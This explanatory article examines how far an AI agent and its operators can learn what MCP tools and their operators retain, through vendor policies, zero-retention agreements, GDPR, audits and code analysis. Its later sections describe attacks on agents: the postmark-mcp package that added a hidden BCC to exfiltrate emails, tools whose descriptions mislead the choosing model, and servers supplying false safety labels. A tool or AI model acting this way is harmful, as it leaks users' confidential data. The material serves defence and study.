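# How an AI agent can check what its tools and subcontracted services retain

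## What a tool can keep after an agent calls it

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop. It chooses a tool, calls it, reads the result and decides what to do next. A tool can be almost anything that software can reach, such as a search engine, a company's database or another agent. The model only produces text, so an ordinary program, called the host, runs the model, passes its calls to the tools and returns the results. Many hosts and tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server.

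When a tool belongs to another company, every call sends data to that company's machines, where the agent can no longer see it. The company may keep the data, or something derived from it, after answering, which is called retention. The call may also have side effects, which are changes beyond the returned result, such as a sent message or an altered permission. How much can an agent, or the people who run it, learn about retention and side effects before making the call?

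Concern about tools collecting private data predates agents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warns in *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools* that Adobe Acrobat, once a plain PDF reader, now has AI features through which people may unintentionally send private documents to cloud services. Agents create more opportunities for such disclosures. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, cite an estimate that one request to an agent may set off 5 to 20 tool calls.

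### One call from start to finish

Suppose a company lawyer asks an agent which clauses of a supply contract allow early termination. The contract is confidential and exists only as a scanned PDF. The host has no software for turning scans into text, but it is connected to an MCP server that a conversion company runs.

The call then follows the steps in *Tools* (2026), part of the current Model Context Protocol specification. The host sends the server a `tools/list` request. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description, a schema (a formal list of the inputs the tool expects) and sometimes annotations, which are labels about the tool's behaviour. The host shows these to the model. The model picks the conversion tool and writes the arguments, here the contract or a link to it, and the host sends them in a `tools/call` request. *Tools* recommends that the host first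 show the user what it will send and let a human refuse the call, but a host can skip both. The conversion company's code then runs, doing whatever its programmers wrote it to do, and returns the text. The host adds the text to the model's context, and the model starts looking for termination clauses.

The model never sees the converter's code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* that the model chooses tools by their descriptions alone, and that MCP has no built-in way to check a description against the tool's code.

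The converter has now received the contract's text, and so has the model's provider if the model runs in a provider's data centre. If the lawyer's firm has a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement with the model provider, the provider has committed not to store inputs and outputs after answering, usually with listed exceptions, but that agreement does not bind the converter. OpenAI tells its customers that data they send to an MCP server falls under that server's own retention policy, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists third-party tools among the things ZDR does not cover.

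The July 2026 revision made MCP connections stateless, but servers can still store data between calls. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the maintainers removed sessions, and a server that must remember something between calls now issues a handle, a short string that the model repeats in later calls. For example, a converter that takes a contract in one call and answers questions about it in the next has to store the contract under its handle in the meantime. The maintainers advise such servers to state their retention policy in the tool's description, where the model can see it before creating anything. This advice is not binding, and it covers only the stored object, not logs or backups.

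### Where copies remain

The converter needs a working copy to do the job. Companies that sell this service keep that copy for very different lengths of time, judging by Google Cloud's *Document AI security and compliance*, Microsoft's privacy page for Azure Document Intelligence, the documentation of the automation company UiPath, LlamaIndex's *Data Privacy & Security* (LlamaIndex sells the converter LlamaParse), SciSpace's *Data privacy and retention* and AWS's *Amazon Textract FAQs*.

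| Service | Uploaded document | Extracted text or data |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, single request | In memory only, never on disk | Comes back in the reply |
| Google Cloud, batch | Usually gone after processing, one day at most | No separate period given |
| Microsoft | Temporary storage, no exact period given | 24 hours, or less if the customer deletes it |
| UiPath | 7 days | 7 days for the full text, 24 hours for extraction results |
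| LlamaIndex | 48 hours, unless the request turns caching off | Length of the agreement, if it goes into a search index |
| SciSpace | 24 hours | Until the customer deletes it |
| AWS, Textract Core | No period given | No period given |
| AWS, Textract Insights (the generative-AI version) | Up to 30 days for abuse detection, no period given for other copies | Delivered to the customer's own storage, no separate period given |

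A buyer who reads only a tool's sales page can get the wrong retention period. LlamaIndex's *Zero Data Retention Document Processing* answers "No" to whether the company stores documents after parsing, explaining that the "parsing layer" needs no persistent storage. The company's technical documentation lists a 48-hour cache as the default. Both statements may be defensible if the cache is outside the parsing layer or the customer has switched it off, but a customer who submits a contract for parsing with the default settings leaves a copy behind for two days.

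Running any online service creates other copies. Engineers use request logs to trace faults. These logs may hold only the time and size of a request, as Google Cloud describes for Document AI, or they may hold its contents. The operator's engineers can read them, and staff at an outside company that hosts them may be able to as well. Logs in Amazon's CloudWatch never expire unless the customer sets a retention period, according to AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch Agent adds support for Configurable Log Group Retention* (2022). Datadog, a monitoring company, warns its customers about this default. New Relic, another monitoring company, keeps logs for 30 or 120 days depending on the plan.

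The tool sends error reports separately. If the conversion crashes on page 12, the report may carry part of that page to an error-tracking company, where the operator's developers will open it. Sentry, one such company, keeps attachments for 30 or 90 days. Datadog's *Data Retention Periods* lists a default of 15 days for errors, but request traces that somebody has viewed stay for the life of the account, so an engineer who looks into a failed conversion can cause its trace to be kept that long.

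Operators keep caches for speed, and usually only their own systems read them. A model provider may cache a derived form of the text. For example, OpenAI's prompt caching can leave encrypted numerical representations of a prompt on its processors' local storage for up to 24 hours. Abuse-monitoring stores are kept so that classifiers, and sometimes human reviewers, can read them. OpenAI keeps prompts, responses and classifier outputs in these stores for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it, and Anthropic has announced a 30-day minimum retention period for its most capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

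Backups can keep a record after a customer erases it. Sentry deletes its backups of event data 30 or 90 days after making them, and until then the administrators who restore systems can still reach the erased record. Analytics records tend to hold less detail, such as who converted a file, when, how many pages it had, and perhaps its name. For a confidential contract, the name alone may reveal too much. Product staff read these records, often through an outside analytics company. New Relic keeps custom events, a common form of analytics record, for 30 or 120 days by default.

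Data kept for training has the least definite retention period. AWS may store documents sent to Textract and use them to improve that service and other Amazon AI technologies, unless the customer opts out. Google Cloud rules this out for Document AI. The policy can also depend on the type of account. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company trains on data from consumer accounts whose owners leave a setting on, but not on code and prompts from commercial customers. The developers who prepare the training data can see the contract, and if a model memorises passages from it, the model's users might see them too. Deleting the source file afterwards does not undo the training.

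A service may also pass the data it receives to other companies, called sub-processors, which can keep copies of their own. LlamaIndex sends documents through outside model providers, with which it has zero-retention agreements, and Google Cloud may use vendors for storage or transmission, under confidentiality terms. The sub-processors' staff and retention periods then matter too, and the lawyer's firm has no agreement with these companies. If the converter is itself an agent, it may also save the contract in its memory or transcript, where whoever controls the account, and perhaps the agent in later tasks, can read it. Anthropic keeps its hosted agents' transcripts until the customer deletes them.

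### Sent, stored, used, deleted

A vendor's assurance about data usually covers one of four facts, but readers tend to assume it covers all four. Two of these facts are whether the contract was sent, meaning it left the lawyer's network, and whether it was stored, meaning a copy remained after the reply. According to Google Cloud, a single Document AI request sends the contract without storing it.

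A tool provider's policy on using data is separate from its policy on storing it. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, but by default it stores that data for abuse monitoring. Use can also include more than training. AWS's *Opt out of use of your content for service improvement*, from its documentation site for China, lists fixing operational issues, evaluating performance and debugging alongside model training. A promise not to train on a customer's data therefore does not by itself stop an engineer from reading it while debugging.

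Deletion terms need the closest reading, because deletion can remove one copy and leave another. According to an answer in Microsoft Q&A's *Deleting BOTH input data AND results from Azure Document Intelligence* (2025), a customer can delete the extracted text immediately but not the PDF, which the service deletes after 24 hours. Under AWS's *AI services opt-out policies*, opting out deletes the copies AWS held for service improvement, but not those it needs to run the service. Deletion can also be slow. OpenAI removes objects from its older Assistants interface 30 days after the customer deletes them.

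### Other side effects, and copies nobody meant to keep

MCP's tool annotations include four hints about a tool's behaviour, but none covers what its operator keeps. The hints indicate whether the tool modifies its environment, whether a change is destructive, whether repeating the call is safe, and whether the tool deals with an open world of outside parties. A converter could leave all of the lawyer's files unchanged, be labelled read-only with some justification, and still keep the contract forever. The server also supplies the labels itself, and the maintainers concede on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that an untrusted server can supply false ones. They refer anyone who needs a guarantee to network controls or sandboxing (running the tool in an isolated environment).

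Shi and colleagues give the example of a tool whose description offers a weather lookup. In the same call, its code also saves the city in a usage history, updates a user profile and reports the query to an analytics service. They note that the developer may have meant no harm and just wanted to make better recommendations later.

A tool can retain data without its developer or operator intending it to. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used automated analysis to check the source code of 10,655 MCP servers. It found a privacy-leakage risk in 1,317 of them (12.4%), meaning a path by which a password, key or personal detail could reach a log, an outgoing request or the tool's own reply. Developers had typically added verbose logging to see what their tools were doing, and the secrets went into the log in plain text, readable by anyone with access to the machine.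 An operator unaware of such logging could promise in good faith to store nothing and be wrong. The 12.4% figure doesn't measure how many servers retain data, because it counts possible paths in code, some of which lead back to the model and not to a disk.

The most deliberate case is what Li and Xu call the semi-honest operator, who runs the tool correctly but keeps the data it receives for profiling or resale. The lawyer gets an accurate conversion whether or not the operator keeps the data.

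### Why outside tests cannot prove that a service kept nothing

No finite set of outside observations can establish that a service keeps nothing. Two converters could process a contract with the same code, except that one, after sending its reply, also saves the contract to a disk that nobody outside the company can reach. Both would give the same answers at the same speed, so an outside tester couldn't tell them apart, however long the test ran.

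A single observation can show that someone retained data. A tester can add a unique, harmless marker, called a canary, to the contract, such as an email address that appears nowhere else. If a message arrives at that address a month later, somebody kept the address or passed it on to someone who did.

If no canary surfaces, that is much weaker evidence. Let *r* be the share of contracts that the converter keeps, and *q* the chance that the tester sees evidence of a kept contract during the test. Each canary then surfaces with probability *rq*. If the tester sends 300 canaries and none surfaces, *rq* is below about 1% with 95% confidence, assuming the trials are independent. This result doesn't limit *r* alone, because *q* may be close to zero, so a converter that stores every contract and never looks at one again would pass the test.

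Under real policies, some retention depends on the content. Even under a ZDR agreement, Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if it flags a session for misuse, and OpenAI keeps images that its classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material. Harmless test contracts shouldn't trigger either rule. An operator could also treat test accounts differently or change its settings after the test.

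All of this applies to someone watching from outside a machine that has already received the readable contract. People who build and buy agents have responded in five ways, some of which try to avoid that situation. Many rely on contracts and published policies, so that an operator who breaks a promise faces consequences. Others read the tool's code before using it, looking for storage that the operator did not mention or did not notice. Testers send marked data and watch the network traffic, which can catch retention but cannot rule it out. Some customers demand remote attestation, a hardware-backed, signed statement of which code a remote machine has loaded. Others limit what they send, either by blacking out the names and prices in the contract first or by converting it on their own computer.

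## Relying on contracts and stated retention policies

Only the operator of a tool can list all the places where it stores data. An outside tester sees the reply and perhaps some network traffic, but the operator's engineers also know about the error tracker, the nightly backup and old log archives. An agreement can make the operator responsible for all of these, including copies the customer didn't think to ask about. It also covers what happens to the data after the reply, including a copy on a hidden disk that no outside test could find.

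A promise not to keep documents only helps if the operator would lose something by breaking it. Suppose keeping documents is worth *g* to the operator, the chance of getting caught is *p*, and the operator would lose *L* if caught. A purely self-interested operator keeps its promise when *pL* is greater than *g*. *p* can be well above the chance of being caught by outside testing alone, because former employees talk, thieves publish stolen databases, and opposing lawyers can demand internal records in a lawsuit. Even a published policy that nobody negotiated carries some legal weight. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission brings cases against companies whose conduct contradicts their privacy statements.

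A small supplier can have little financial reason to keep its retention promise. Many software agreements cap damages at the fees the customer paid over the past year. If the law firm pays the converter $2,000 a year and a breach has a one in a hundred chance of being discovered, the converter's expected damages are at most $20. Fines and lost customers would add to that, but a firm that relies on an agreement should read the liability clause as closely as the retention clause.

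### What European law requires of a processor

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets minimum terms for these agreements when they involve personal data. It distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to process the data, from a processor, who processes it on the controller's behalf. Here the law firm would normally be the controller and the conversion company its processor.

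Article 28 of the GDPR requires a binding written contract between the controller and the processor, stating what data the processor handles, for what purpose and for how long. The processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or member-state law requires otherwise. It must secure the data, bind its staff to confidentiality and help the controller answer people who ask to see or erase their data. When the service ends, it must delete or return the data, as the controller chooses. It must also give the controller the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and allow audits and inspections.

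A processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it brings in a sub-processor. If the authorisation is general, the processor must tell the controller about each new sub-processor so that the controller can object. The processor must impose the same data-protection duties on the sub-processor by contract, and it remains fully liable to the controller if the sub-processor fails to meet them. Regulators can fine a company that breaches Article 28 up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

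These rules cover only part of the lawyer's document. The names and signatures in it are personal data, but the price of steel is not, so the firm needs an ordinary confidentiality clause to protect the price. The deletion duty in Article 28 also begins when the service ends, not when each call ends. If the firm uses the converter for five years and never sets a shorter retention period, the converter could keep all five years of documents without breaching that duty. The firm would still have a problem, because as the controller it may not keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than it needs to.

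### What zero data retention promises

A zero data retention (ZDR) agreement limits retention to the duration of each request. OpenAI also promises eligible customers, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), that its staff cannot review their prompts or responses. Anthropic commits not to store customer data "at rest" after returning the response, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. That wording allows short-lived copies in memory, where Anthropic holds prompt caches until they expire.

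A promise of zero data retention covers less than the name suggests. Anthropic's applies to its main programming interface (the Messages API), to token counting, and to its coding agent under some commercial arrangements. It does not apply to its testing console, its consumer plans, or the chat interface of its business plans. It also excludes features of the programming interface that need storage. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days, data from code-execution containers for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until the customer deletes them.

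Anthropic also retains the results of its safety classifiers, even for ZDR customers. If a host asks for strict checking of tool inputs, Anthropic caches the tool's schema for up to 24 hours after its last use. A schema can list the permitted values of an input, so a law firm that listed its clients' names as options for a "client" field would leave those names in the cache. For this reason, Anthropic warns healthcare customers not to put patient information in schemas.

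A provider can also narrow its ZDR coverage later. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers after written notice. Since June 2026, Anthropic has applied its 30-day retention rule for its most capable models to ZDR customers too, with some exceptions. A firm that signed a ZDR agreement in 2025 therefore needs to check whether the agreement still covers the model it uses today.

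### What a SOC 2 audit examines

Customers rarely inspect a supplier themselves. Most ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The criteria for disposing of confidential data belong to the confidentiality category, so an audit of security alone may not test deletion. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

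To test a deletion control, an auditor might read the rule that removes converted files after 24 hours, look at the settings on the live system and check a sample of job records. A customer could hardly get this evidence any other way. But the auditor starts from the company's own description of its system, and the sample is unlikely to include a debug log missing from that description. The report may also leave out the controls of a hosting company or another supplier, in which case the customer also needs that supplier's report. The audit doesn't impose a retention period, so a converter can receive a clean report even if its policy is to keep every document for seven years.

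The parts of a SOC 2 report that are useful to the lawyer are the system description, the list of suppliers left out of the audit, and the failures the auditor recorded, none of which appear in a "SOC 2 compliant" badge on a website.

### Reading a policy for one call

Retention policies apply to accounts, products and features, so the lawyer's firm has to work out which terms govern a particular call. For example, the host might run an OpenAI model through the Responses API and let OpenAI's servers call the converter over MCP.

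The firm first finds the endpoint, the address to which the host sends its request. OpenAI's documentation lists each endpoint in a table that separates abuse-monitoring logs from application state, which is data that a feature stores to work. For the Responses endpoint, the table gives application state as "None, see below for exceptions". According to the notes below the table, OpenAI stores the response for at least 30 days by default, so somebody who read only the table would wrongly conclude that OpenAI stores no application state for the call.

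The account's settings come next. Besides ZDR, OpenAI offers approved customers an intermediate arrangement called Modified Abuse Monitoring.

| Account setting | Customer content in abuse-monitoring logs | Application state for a Responses call |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Up to 30 days | At least 30 days, unless the host sets `store` to false |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | None, apart from rare cases involving images and files | At least 30 days, unless the host sets `store` to false |
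| ZDR | None, apart from rare cases involving images and files | None, apart from features such as background mode, which stores the response for about 10 minutes |

The firm then looks for exceptions. OpenAI's terms let it keep abuse-monitoring logs for longer than 30 days if the law requires it, or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Retention also varies by feature. If the host uploads the scanned PDF to OpenAI's Files endpoint and then refers to it in the request, OpenAI keeps the PDF until someone deletes it or a preset expiry date passes. This applies even to ZDR accounts, because the Files endpoint is not eligible for ZDR. Sending the PDF inside the request avoids that copy.

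Retention at Anthropic depends largely on which machine calls the converter. If the host makes the call itself and passes the converted text to the model through the Messages API, a ZDR agreement covers Anthropic's side. The host can instead ask Anthropic's servers to make the call, through a feature called the MCP connector, and the lawyer would get the same answer about termination clauses. But ZDR does not cover the connector, so Anthropic's standard terms apply. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days.

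### What model providers say about other companies' tools

None of this covers the copy the converter keeps, which OpenAI and Anthropic both leave to the converter's policy. Their other guidance on third-party servers is mostly about choosing whom to trust. OpenAI warns that a malicious MCP server can take sensitive data from anything that enters the model's context, which may include far more than the document the lawyer meant to convert. Anthropic describes the custom connectors that users add to its Claude apps as unverified third-party services and advises connecting only to trusted organisations. It also logs the parameters and responses of tool calls, so a call through a connector can leave one copy with the tool's operator and another with Anthropic.

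Microsoft's *Connect agents to Model Context Protocol servers*, which covers its Foundry agent service, explains the legal position most fully. It tells customers that Microsoft does not test or verify third-party servers and accepts no responsibility for their use. The terms between the customer and the server's operator apply. Microsoft advises customers to find out where an operator keeps data and for how long, and to prefer servers that a service provider hosts itself over third-party proxies. It also recommends logging all data shared with these servers for auditing. That is sensible, but the log is another copy of the confidential document, so the firm needs a retention period for it.

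Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* concentrates on malicious tools and on trusted servers that silently add new tools. It tells customers to verify the source of every tool and to allow only specific tools, but gives no advice on what data a legitimate tool may keep. In practice, the customer has to get retention terms from each tool's operator, and an agent that can pick from hundreds of tools may call one whose terms the customer hasn't read.

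### Whether an agent can read the promise

A machine-readable retention period would help an agent choose between two converters, but MCP has no field for one. The current specification, announced on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), still has only a display title and the same four yes-or-no hints. The first three columns below give the hints' definitions and defaults from the MCP schema, and the last shows how a converter that keeps every document could fill them in.

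| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | Possible label for a converter that keeps everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | True, if "environment" means the customer's files |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, not only additions | True | False, because saving a copy only adds something |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | True, if a repeat call does not create a second copy |
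| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open world of outside entities | True | False, if it contacts no other service |

The second and third hints apply only to tools that are not read-only. Some of these definitions even work against a customer worried about retention. Deleting a file counts as destructive but storing one does not, so a host that asks for confirmation only before destructive calls would ask before deleting a file but not before storing one. The schema's example of a closed-world tool is a memory tool, which exists to keep data.

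The July revision did not change the hints, but it added two fields, `ttlMs` and `cacheScope`. Model Context Protocol's list of changes shows that these fields apply to data the server sends to the client. They indicate how long a client may treat a server's list of tools or a document from it as fresh, and whether shared intermediaries may cache it. They do not indicate how long the server keeps what the client sends.

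A retention field is not an obvious next step either. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists four draft proposals, on checks before a call, trust and sensitivity, a fuller set of annotations, and model preferences. The trust and sensitivity draft comes closest to covering retention. In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, which contributes sample code for that draft, kapil8811 says servers could declare how sensitive data is and where a tool's inputs and outputs go. A customer could then learn that a document goes to an outside service, but not how long the service keeps it. An operator can already publish a retention period under a key of its own choosing in a tool's free-form metadata, but Model Context Protocol points out that off-the-shelf clients will not read a key they don't recognize.

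Tool developers have made little use of the existing risk labels. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) counted these labels across the official MCP registry as of 27 July 2026. They sent a `tools/list` request to all 9,234 servers with a remote address, without calling any tools. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools.

Overall, 74.0% of the tools had at least one hint, but a single publisher supplied 45.0% of all the tools and had filled in all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, 52.8% of tools had at least one hint and the rest had no annotation at all.

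Servers provided much less usable information through `destructiveHint`, which Trofimov and Novikov call the one field about risk. They had set it on 65.8% of tools, but it was applicable on just 12.9%, because most of the tools that had it were also labelled read-only, which makes the hint irrelevant. Only 3.1% of tools, roughly 3,000, were labelled destructive. Removing the dominant publisher barely changed the last two figures, which became 11.7% and 3.2%. These figures describe labels, not behaviour, so the other 97% of tools may not all be harmless. A host that follows the specification's cautious defaults would treat every unlabelled tool as potentially destructive, although clients vary in how strictly they do this, according to Model Context Protocol.

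When developers first proposed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. A retention field would have this problem too. Under the specification, clients must never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers, and some ordinary tool descriptions already contradict the code. Still, if an operator published a retention period of 24 hours, a customer could compare it with the signed agreement and cite it in a dispute.

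To find out a tool's retention period, an agent currently has to find and read the operator's written policy. Current models can do that, but the public policy may not be enough, because retention also depends on the firm's account settings and signed terms. Anthropic, for example, refers customers to their contracts for the current scope of ZDR. Somebody at the firm would have to give the agent that information, or put only tools with acceptable terms on the host's list of permitted tools.

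### When a court overrides the promise

In 2025 a court stopped OpenAI from keeping its promise to delete user data. The New York Times and other plaintiffs were suing the company over copyright and wanted it to preserve users' conversations as possible evidence. On 13 May, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete from then on. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats and API logs within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them indefinitely.

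According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a ZDR agreement. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans or API customers who used ZDR endpoints. OpenAI did store Enterprise conversations, but the court clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the order excluded them. OpenAI had never stored ZDR customers' prompts and responses, so it had none to preserve.

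OpenAI asked the magistrate judge to reconsider and appealed to the district judge, arguing that the order was far too broad and conflicted with its privacy commitments. It complied in the meantime, moving the data to a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access, and only to meet legal obligations.

The obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days, and Judge Wang formally lifted it in an order of 9 October. Willison (2025) reports in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that logs already saved under the earlier order remained accessible, and that OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged. OpenAI announced that October that it would keep a limited set of user data from April to September 2025, though it no longer had to retain conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland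 or the United Kingdom. The set probably begins in April because chats that users had deleted in the month before the order were still waiting to be erased.

OpenAI had stated its 30-day deletion policy honestly, but a customer who read it correctly and checked that the company followed it could still have had data stored for months longer. The GDPR does not remove this risk. Article 28 lets a processor keep data after the service ends only where EU or member-state law requires it, so an American court order to keep data can leave a processor with conflicting duties.

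An order like this one does not affect data that a provider never stores. A ZDR agreement therefore protects data better than a promise of quick deletion, but only data that the agreement keeps off the provider's disks. If the lawyer's host had uploaded the scanned PDF to the Files endpoint, OpenAI would have stored a copy despite the firm's ZDR agreement. A converter that deletes documents after 24 hours could also be ordered to stop deleting them, and the firm's agreement with OpenAI would not cover the converter.

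## Reading the tool's code before using it

A programmer at the conversion company might add a line that logs each document's text and then forget about it. The company's agreements and policies won't mention that log, but anyone who reads the source code can find the line before sending a document.

The model chooses a tool from its description alone, but the code shows whether the tool writes the text it receives to a file, passes it to a logger or sends it to another address. Reading the code can also reveal behaviour that a test from outside would rarely trigger, such as saving a document only when its conversion fails. Few people have time to read the code of every tool they use, but two research groups have used language models and program-analysis software to examine thousands of tools.

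### When a description and its code disagree

Shi and colleagues treat a tool as a pair, *T* = (*D*, *C*). *D* is everything the model can see about the tool, and *C* is its code. They write Φ for what a tool does and Ψ for the set of effects it has on its surroundings, and they distinguish what the description claims from what the code actually does. A tool has a description-code inconsistency (DCI) under this condition:

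DCI(*T*) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

A tool's description is inconsistent with its code if the claimed function differs from the actual one, or if the code has an effect that the description leaves out. The description may list effects that the code doesn't have, so a tool is still consistent if its description says it may write a file and it never does.

The weather tool that also stores the user's query history is described as returning the weather for a city. The code does this, so Φ_claim equals Φ_act. The description mentions no side effects, so Ψ_claim is empty, but Ψ_act contains three. Under Shi and colleagues' taxonomy, saving the history and updating the user profile would count as undeclared "state mutation", and reporting to an analytics service as "data leakage". The tool is inconsistent because Ψ_claim includes none of these effects.

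The developer could fix this inconsistency by adding a sentence to the description, and the tool would still keep as much data as before. A clean DCI result therefore means that the tool has disclosed its effects. A customer still has to read the description to find out whether those effects include keeping the data.

### How DCIChecker compares them

Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker, a program that makes this comparison automatically. It starts by collecting the code behind a tool. Most of the work often happens in helper functions in other files, not in the tool's main function, so DCIChecker follows calls to the project's own functions up to three levels deep. It also lists the calls most likely to have side effects, such as network requests and file deletions, along with any addresses or file names written directly into the code.

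Three levels are enough for most tools. Of the calls that DCIChecker found at the third level, only 4.7% led to more of the project's own code. Another 43.3% led to outside libraries, which DCIChecker does not read.

DCIChecker then has a language model compare the description with the collected code. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. DCIChecker uses one prompt to check whether the two are consistent and a separate prompt to check whether they are inconsistent. Each time, the model gives its reasons and names the type of any mismatch. If the two answers agree, including on the type, DCIChecker accepts them. If they disagree, it uses a third prompt to give the model both sets of reasons and get a final verdict.

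The researchers ask both questions because models tend to go along with a question's framing. They measured this bias on 400 real tools that they had checked by hand. In the table below, precision is the share of flagged tools that were inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent tools that the method flagged.

| Questions put to the model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Only "is it consistent?" | 95.88% | 47.21% |
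| Only "is it inconsistent?" | 78.80% | 100.00% |
| Both, with arbitration | 96.00% | 97.46% |

Simply asking an agent whether a tool's code matches its description, the method in the first row, missed more than half of the real mismatches. The same method caught 91.79% of mismatches that the researchers had made up for a separate test, so real ones seem to be harder to spot.

The recall of 97.46% is probably too high for tools in general. The researchers drew 200 of the 400 tools from those DCIChecker had flagged and 200 from those it had passed, and found five missed mismatches in the second group. In the full dataset, DCIChecker passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged. If it missed mismatches at the same rate among all the tools it passed, it overlooked about 380 inconsistent tools and correctly flagged about 1,830, for a recall of around 83%. Because this estimate rests on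 only five misses, the recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 92%. DCIChecker still did far better than the general security scanners that Shi and colleagues tried. Bandit, the best of them for Python code, flagged 34 of the 197 real mismatches.

### A "local" converter that uploads the file

DCIChecker extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. It could compare code with description for only 17,030 of them, because the rest had no description. It flagged 1,907 tools as inconsistent, or 9.93% of all the tools and 11.20% of those it could compare. The flagged tools came from 775 servers (35.00%).

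Most of these mismatches have little to do with retention. The most common type, at 35.4%, was a description that promised something the code couldn't do. Undeclared side effects were the main problem in 24.8% of cases, or about 470 tools, and these include tools that merely used a lot of processing power or disk space. The problems were also concentrated, with 183 servers accounting for 60.3% of the flagged tools. Finding an undisclosed upload in one tool is therefore a reason to read the server's other tools too.

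One of the flagged tools could easily have ended up in the lawyer's host. Its description reads "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" (OCR turns scanned images into text), but its code uploads the PDF to an external service, as anyone reading the code would see immediately. Shi and colleagues read the description as claiming that the conversion happens locally. The developer may only have meant that the PDF starts out on the user's disk, but a model looking for a converter that keeps a contract inside the firm could choose this tool because of the word "local".

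Another document tool's description discloses that it sends files to an outside service called Unstructured and returns their text. The description omits that the code also saves the extracted content to a JSON file on the machine where the tool runs. The researchers classify this as excessive resource use, since the files pile up and fill the disk. For the law firm, each file would also be another copy of a confidential document.

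### Following a secret into a log

Yan and colleagues used a program called MCPPrivacyDetector to search for leaks of passwords, keys and personal details. It uses taint analysis, which traces data through code without running it. The analyst first defines sources, where sensitive values enter the program, and sinks, where values become visible to others. The software marks every value from a source as "tainted" and follows it as the code copies it to another variable, passes it to another function, or stores it in an object and reads it back. If a tainted value can reach a sink, the software reports the path.

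MCPPrivacyDetector recognises many sources by their names, such as `api_key`, `password` or `email`. It then discards lookalikes such as `tokens_used`, which usually counts pieces of text a model has processed, and `len(secret)`, which gives only a secret's length. The sinks are print and log statements, outgoing web requests and the tool's own replies.

Yan and colleagues describe a server whose code puts an access token in the headers of a request to another service, then writes all the headers to a debug log. The token has passed from a source, through the headers, to a sink, and anyone who can read the log can use it to act as the token's owner. If the operator forwards its logs to a central store with no expiry date, the token stays there indefinitely.

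Logging like this accounts for most of the 1,317 servers that MCPPrivacyDetector flagged. It found credentials reaching a print or log statement in 1,110 servers and personal details reaching one in 628, with some overlap. It found sensitive variables reaching an outgoing request or a tool's reply in only 43. Retention without hostile intent is therefore much easier to find in this code than deliberate theft, although a thief would presumably take more care to hide the theft.

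Yan and colleagues checked 200 flagged servers by hand and confirmed leaks in 192. They also report finding no missed leaks, but they checked only flagged servers, so the share of leaking servers that the software misses is unknown. They also define leaks broadly. One of their examples is a server that sends an API key to the search company Brave in a request header, which is how Brave's customers normally identify themselves.

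A converter could pass this check and still log entire contracts. The contract's text would probably be in a variable named something like `text`, which matches none of the sensitive names. DCIChecker might miss it too, because its list of risky calls does not include logging. To check a converter properly, a reviewer would have to treat the uploaded document as the source and every file write, log statement and outgoing request as a sink. Even then, the code may not show whether the operator has turned on debug logging, since that is often a setting on the live system.

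### One added line in postmark-mcp

Both studies examined code at a single point in time. A developer can later turn a harmless tool into one that steals data by changing very little, as happened with postmark-mcp in September 2025.

Postmark is an email delivery service with an official MCP server that lets agents send email. On 15 September, a developer with the username phanpak published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. Postmark has since said that it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its server on npm. According to Koi, the security company that reported the theft, the developer had copied Postmark's code from GitHub, and the first fifteen versions worked as users expected.

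The developer released version 1.0.16 on 17 September, according to The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025). That version added one line that put the developer's address in the blind-copy (BCC) field of outgoing emails. Whenever an agent sent an email with the package's ordinary sending tool, the developer received a copy, including any attachments. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* reproduces the full code of version 1.0.18, which also contains a separate tool for template-based emails, without the extra line.

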